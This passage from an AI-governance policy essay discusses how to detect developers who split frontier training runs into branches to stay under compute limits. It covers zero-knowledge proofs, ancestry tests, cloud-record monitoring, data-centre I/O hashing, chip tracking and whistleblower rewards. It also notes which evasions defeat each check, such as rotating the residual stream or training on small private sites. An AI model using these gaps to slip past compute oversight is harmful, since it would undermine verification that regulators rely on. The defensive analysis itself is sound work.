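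That proof concerns what a model can do, so it would be equally valid for a branch and for an independently trained model. Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a verification system in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would commit to hashes of the starting weights, data and architecture. During training, the system would hash intermediate results and the traffic between machines, and an auditor could demand a proof for any step. They think the system could reach a deployable prototype in about 36 months and add roughly 2 to 10% to training costs, but it has not yet been built,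 and they list 13 open problems.

Their design could also enforce a limit on compute as training proceeds:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + compute of step t

No proof is possible once the total exceeds the declared maximum. But if the counter starts at zero when a branch begins, it leaves out the ancestor's training. Starting it at the registered 30 units would include that training, and each of the eight branches would finish at 45, still below 100. The counter can't add up branches at different sites, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave training across several data centres to future work.

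A private ancestry test might be easier than a proof of training, because the computation it needs wouldn't depend on the number of training steps. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a system called ZkAudit already lets auditors choose a function after the developer has committed to the weights and data, and receive a proof of its result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of this general kind, which certify a property instead of every calculation, from proofs of training. Testing ancestry this way is difficult because the function needs two models, and neither owner may see the other's.

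One possible solution is to compare short summaries:

1. Both owners register hashes of their weights.
2. The inspector then picks a random seed, which fixes a set of random projections.
3. Each owner calculates the centred residual signature of every layer and projects it down to 10,000 numbers.
4. Each owner proves in zero knowledge that these numbers came from the registered weights.
5. The inspector calculates the similarity of the two summaries.

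Random projections roughly preserve similarity, and a summary of 10,000 numbers would typically have an error of about 0.01 per layer. Two branches that had each drifted as far as Code Llama did from Llama 2 should score about 0.11, so the inspector could still recognise them. In a model with a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the summary would be less than a thousandth the size of the signature. Nobody has built or tested this, and rotating the residual stream would defeat it, as it defeats the ordinary signature.

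Proving that some set of weight differences turns one model into another would not prove ancestry, because such differences exist between any two models of the same shape. *ZKPROV* (2025), a system for proving which data a language model was trained on, includes a proof of this kind for a base model and its fine-tuned version, with the differences kept hidden. A proof of ancestry would also have to show that the differences are much smaller than, or otherwise unlike, those between unrelated models.

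### Evidence that does not need the weights

Cloud providers can look for split training in records they mostly keep already. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a procedure that works without the customer's code, data or weights:

1. Flag every job that might be training, from its total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines.
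2. Group each customer's flagged jobs, using verified identities and records shared between providers.
3. Add up jobs that ran one after another.
4. Add up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. Inspect the customer if any total exceeds the threshold.

Seferis and Fist conclude that this would catch every method of splitting they considered except pieces that train almost independently before somebody combines them, as branches do. They set the limit on data exchange by multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reducing the product by a few orders of magnitude. For 100 billion weights at two bytes each and 100,000 updates, a thousandth of the product is 20 terabytes. A branch that downloads its ancestor once and uploads its result once moves only 0.4 terabytes.

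Cloud records and ancestry tests therefore partly fill each other's gaps. Providers can see the traffic from frequent averaging, and an ancestry test can link branches that merge only once. Neither helps with an ensemble of independently trained models, which may exchange nothing until after training. Cloud records also don't cover 16 chips in a private room.

Inspectors could record an ancestor's arrival at a known data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the original data, and an auditor can later demand any part of it for checking in a secure facility. An obvious choice would be a 200-gigabyte delivery that arrived shortly before training began, since the file inside might match a registered ancestor. The device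 must be installed before the delivery, and guards must make sure that nobody carries in a disk.

Chip tracking can connect two sites through their owner or supplier, whatever their models look like. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that methods for enforcing export controls could later serve an AI agreement, but that the methods should prompt investigations, not replace them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that assigns 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a known company, which leaves 4.5 million unassigned. If 100,000 of those were in unknown hands, they could fill 6,250 sites with 16 chips each.

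Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The other three are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. They consider the layers based on people the most readily available, since the technical ones still need years of development. But their analysis covers thousands of chips running for months, and eight sites of 16 chips have only 128 in total. Such a small operation needs few staff, so fewer people could report it.

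Money might persuade an insider to report a split training run. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. In a split training run, an insider would only have to give an inspector the 64-character hash of the ancestor, not the weights themselves. The inspector could then search for the same file at every other suspected site.
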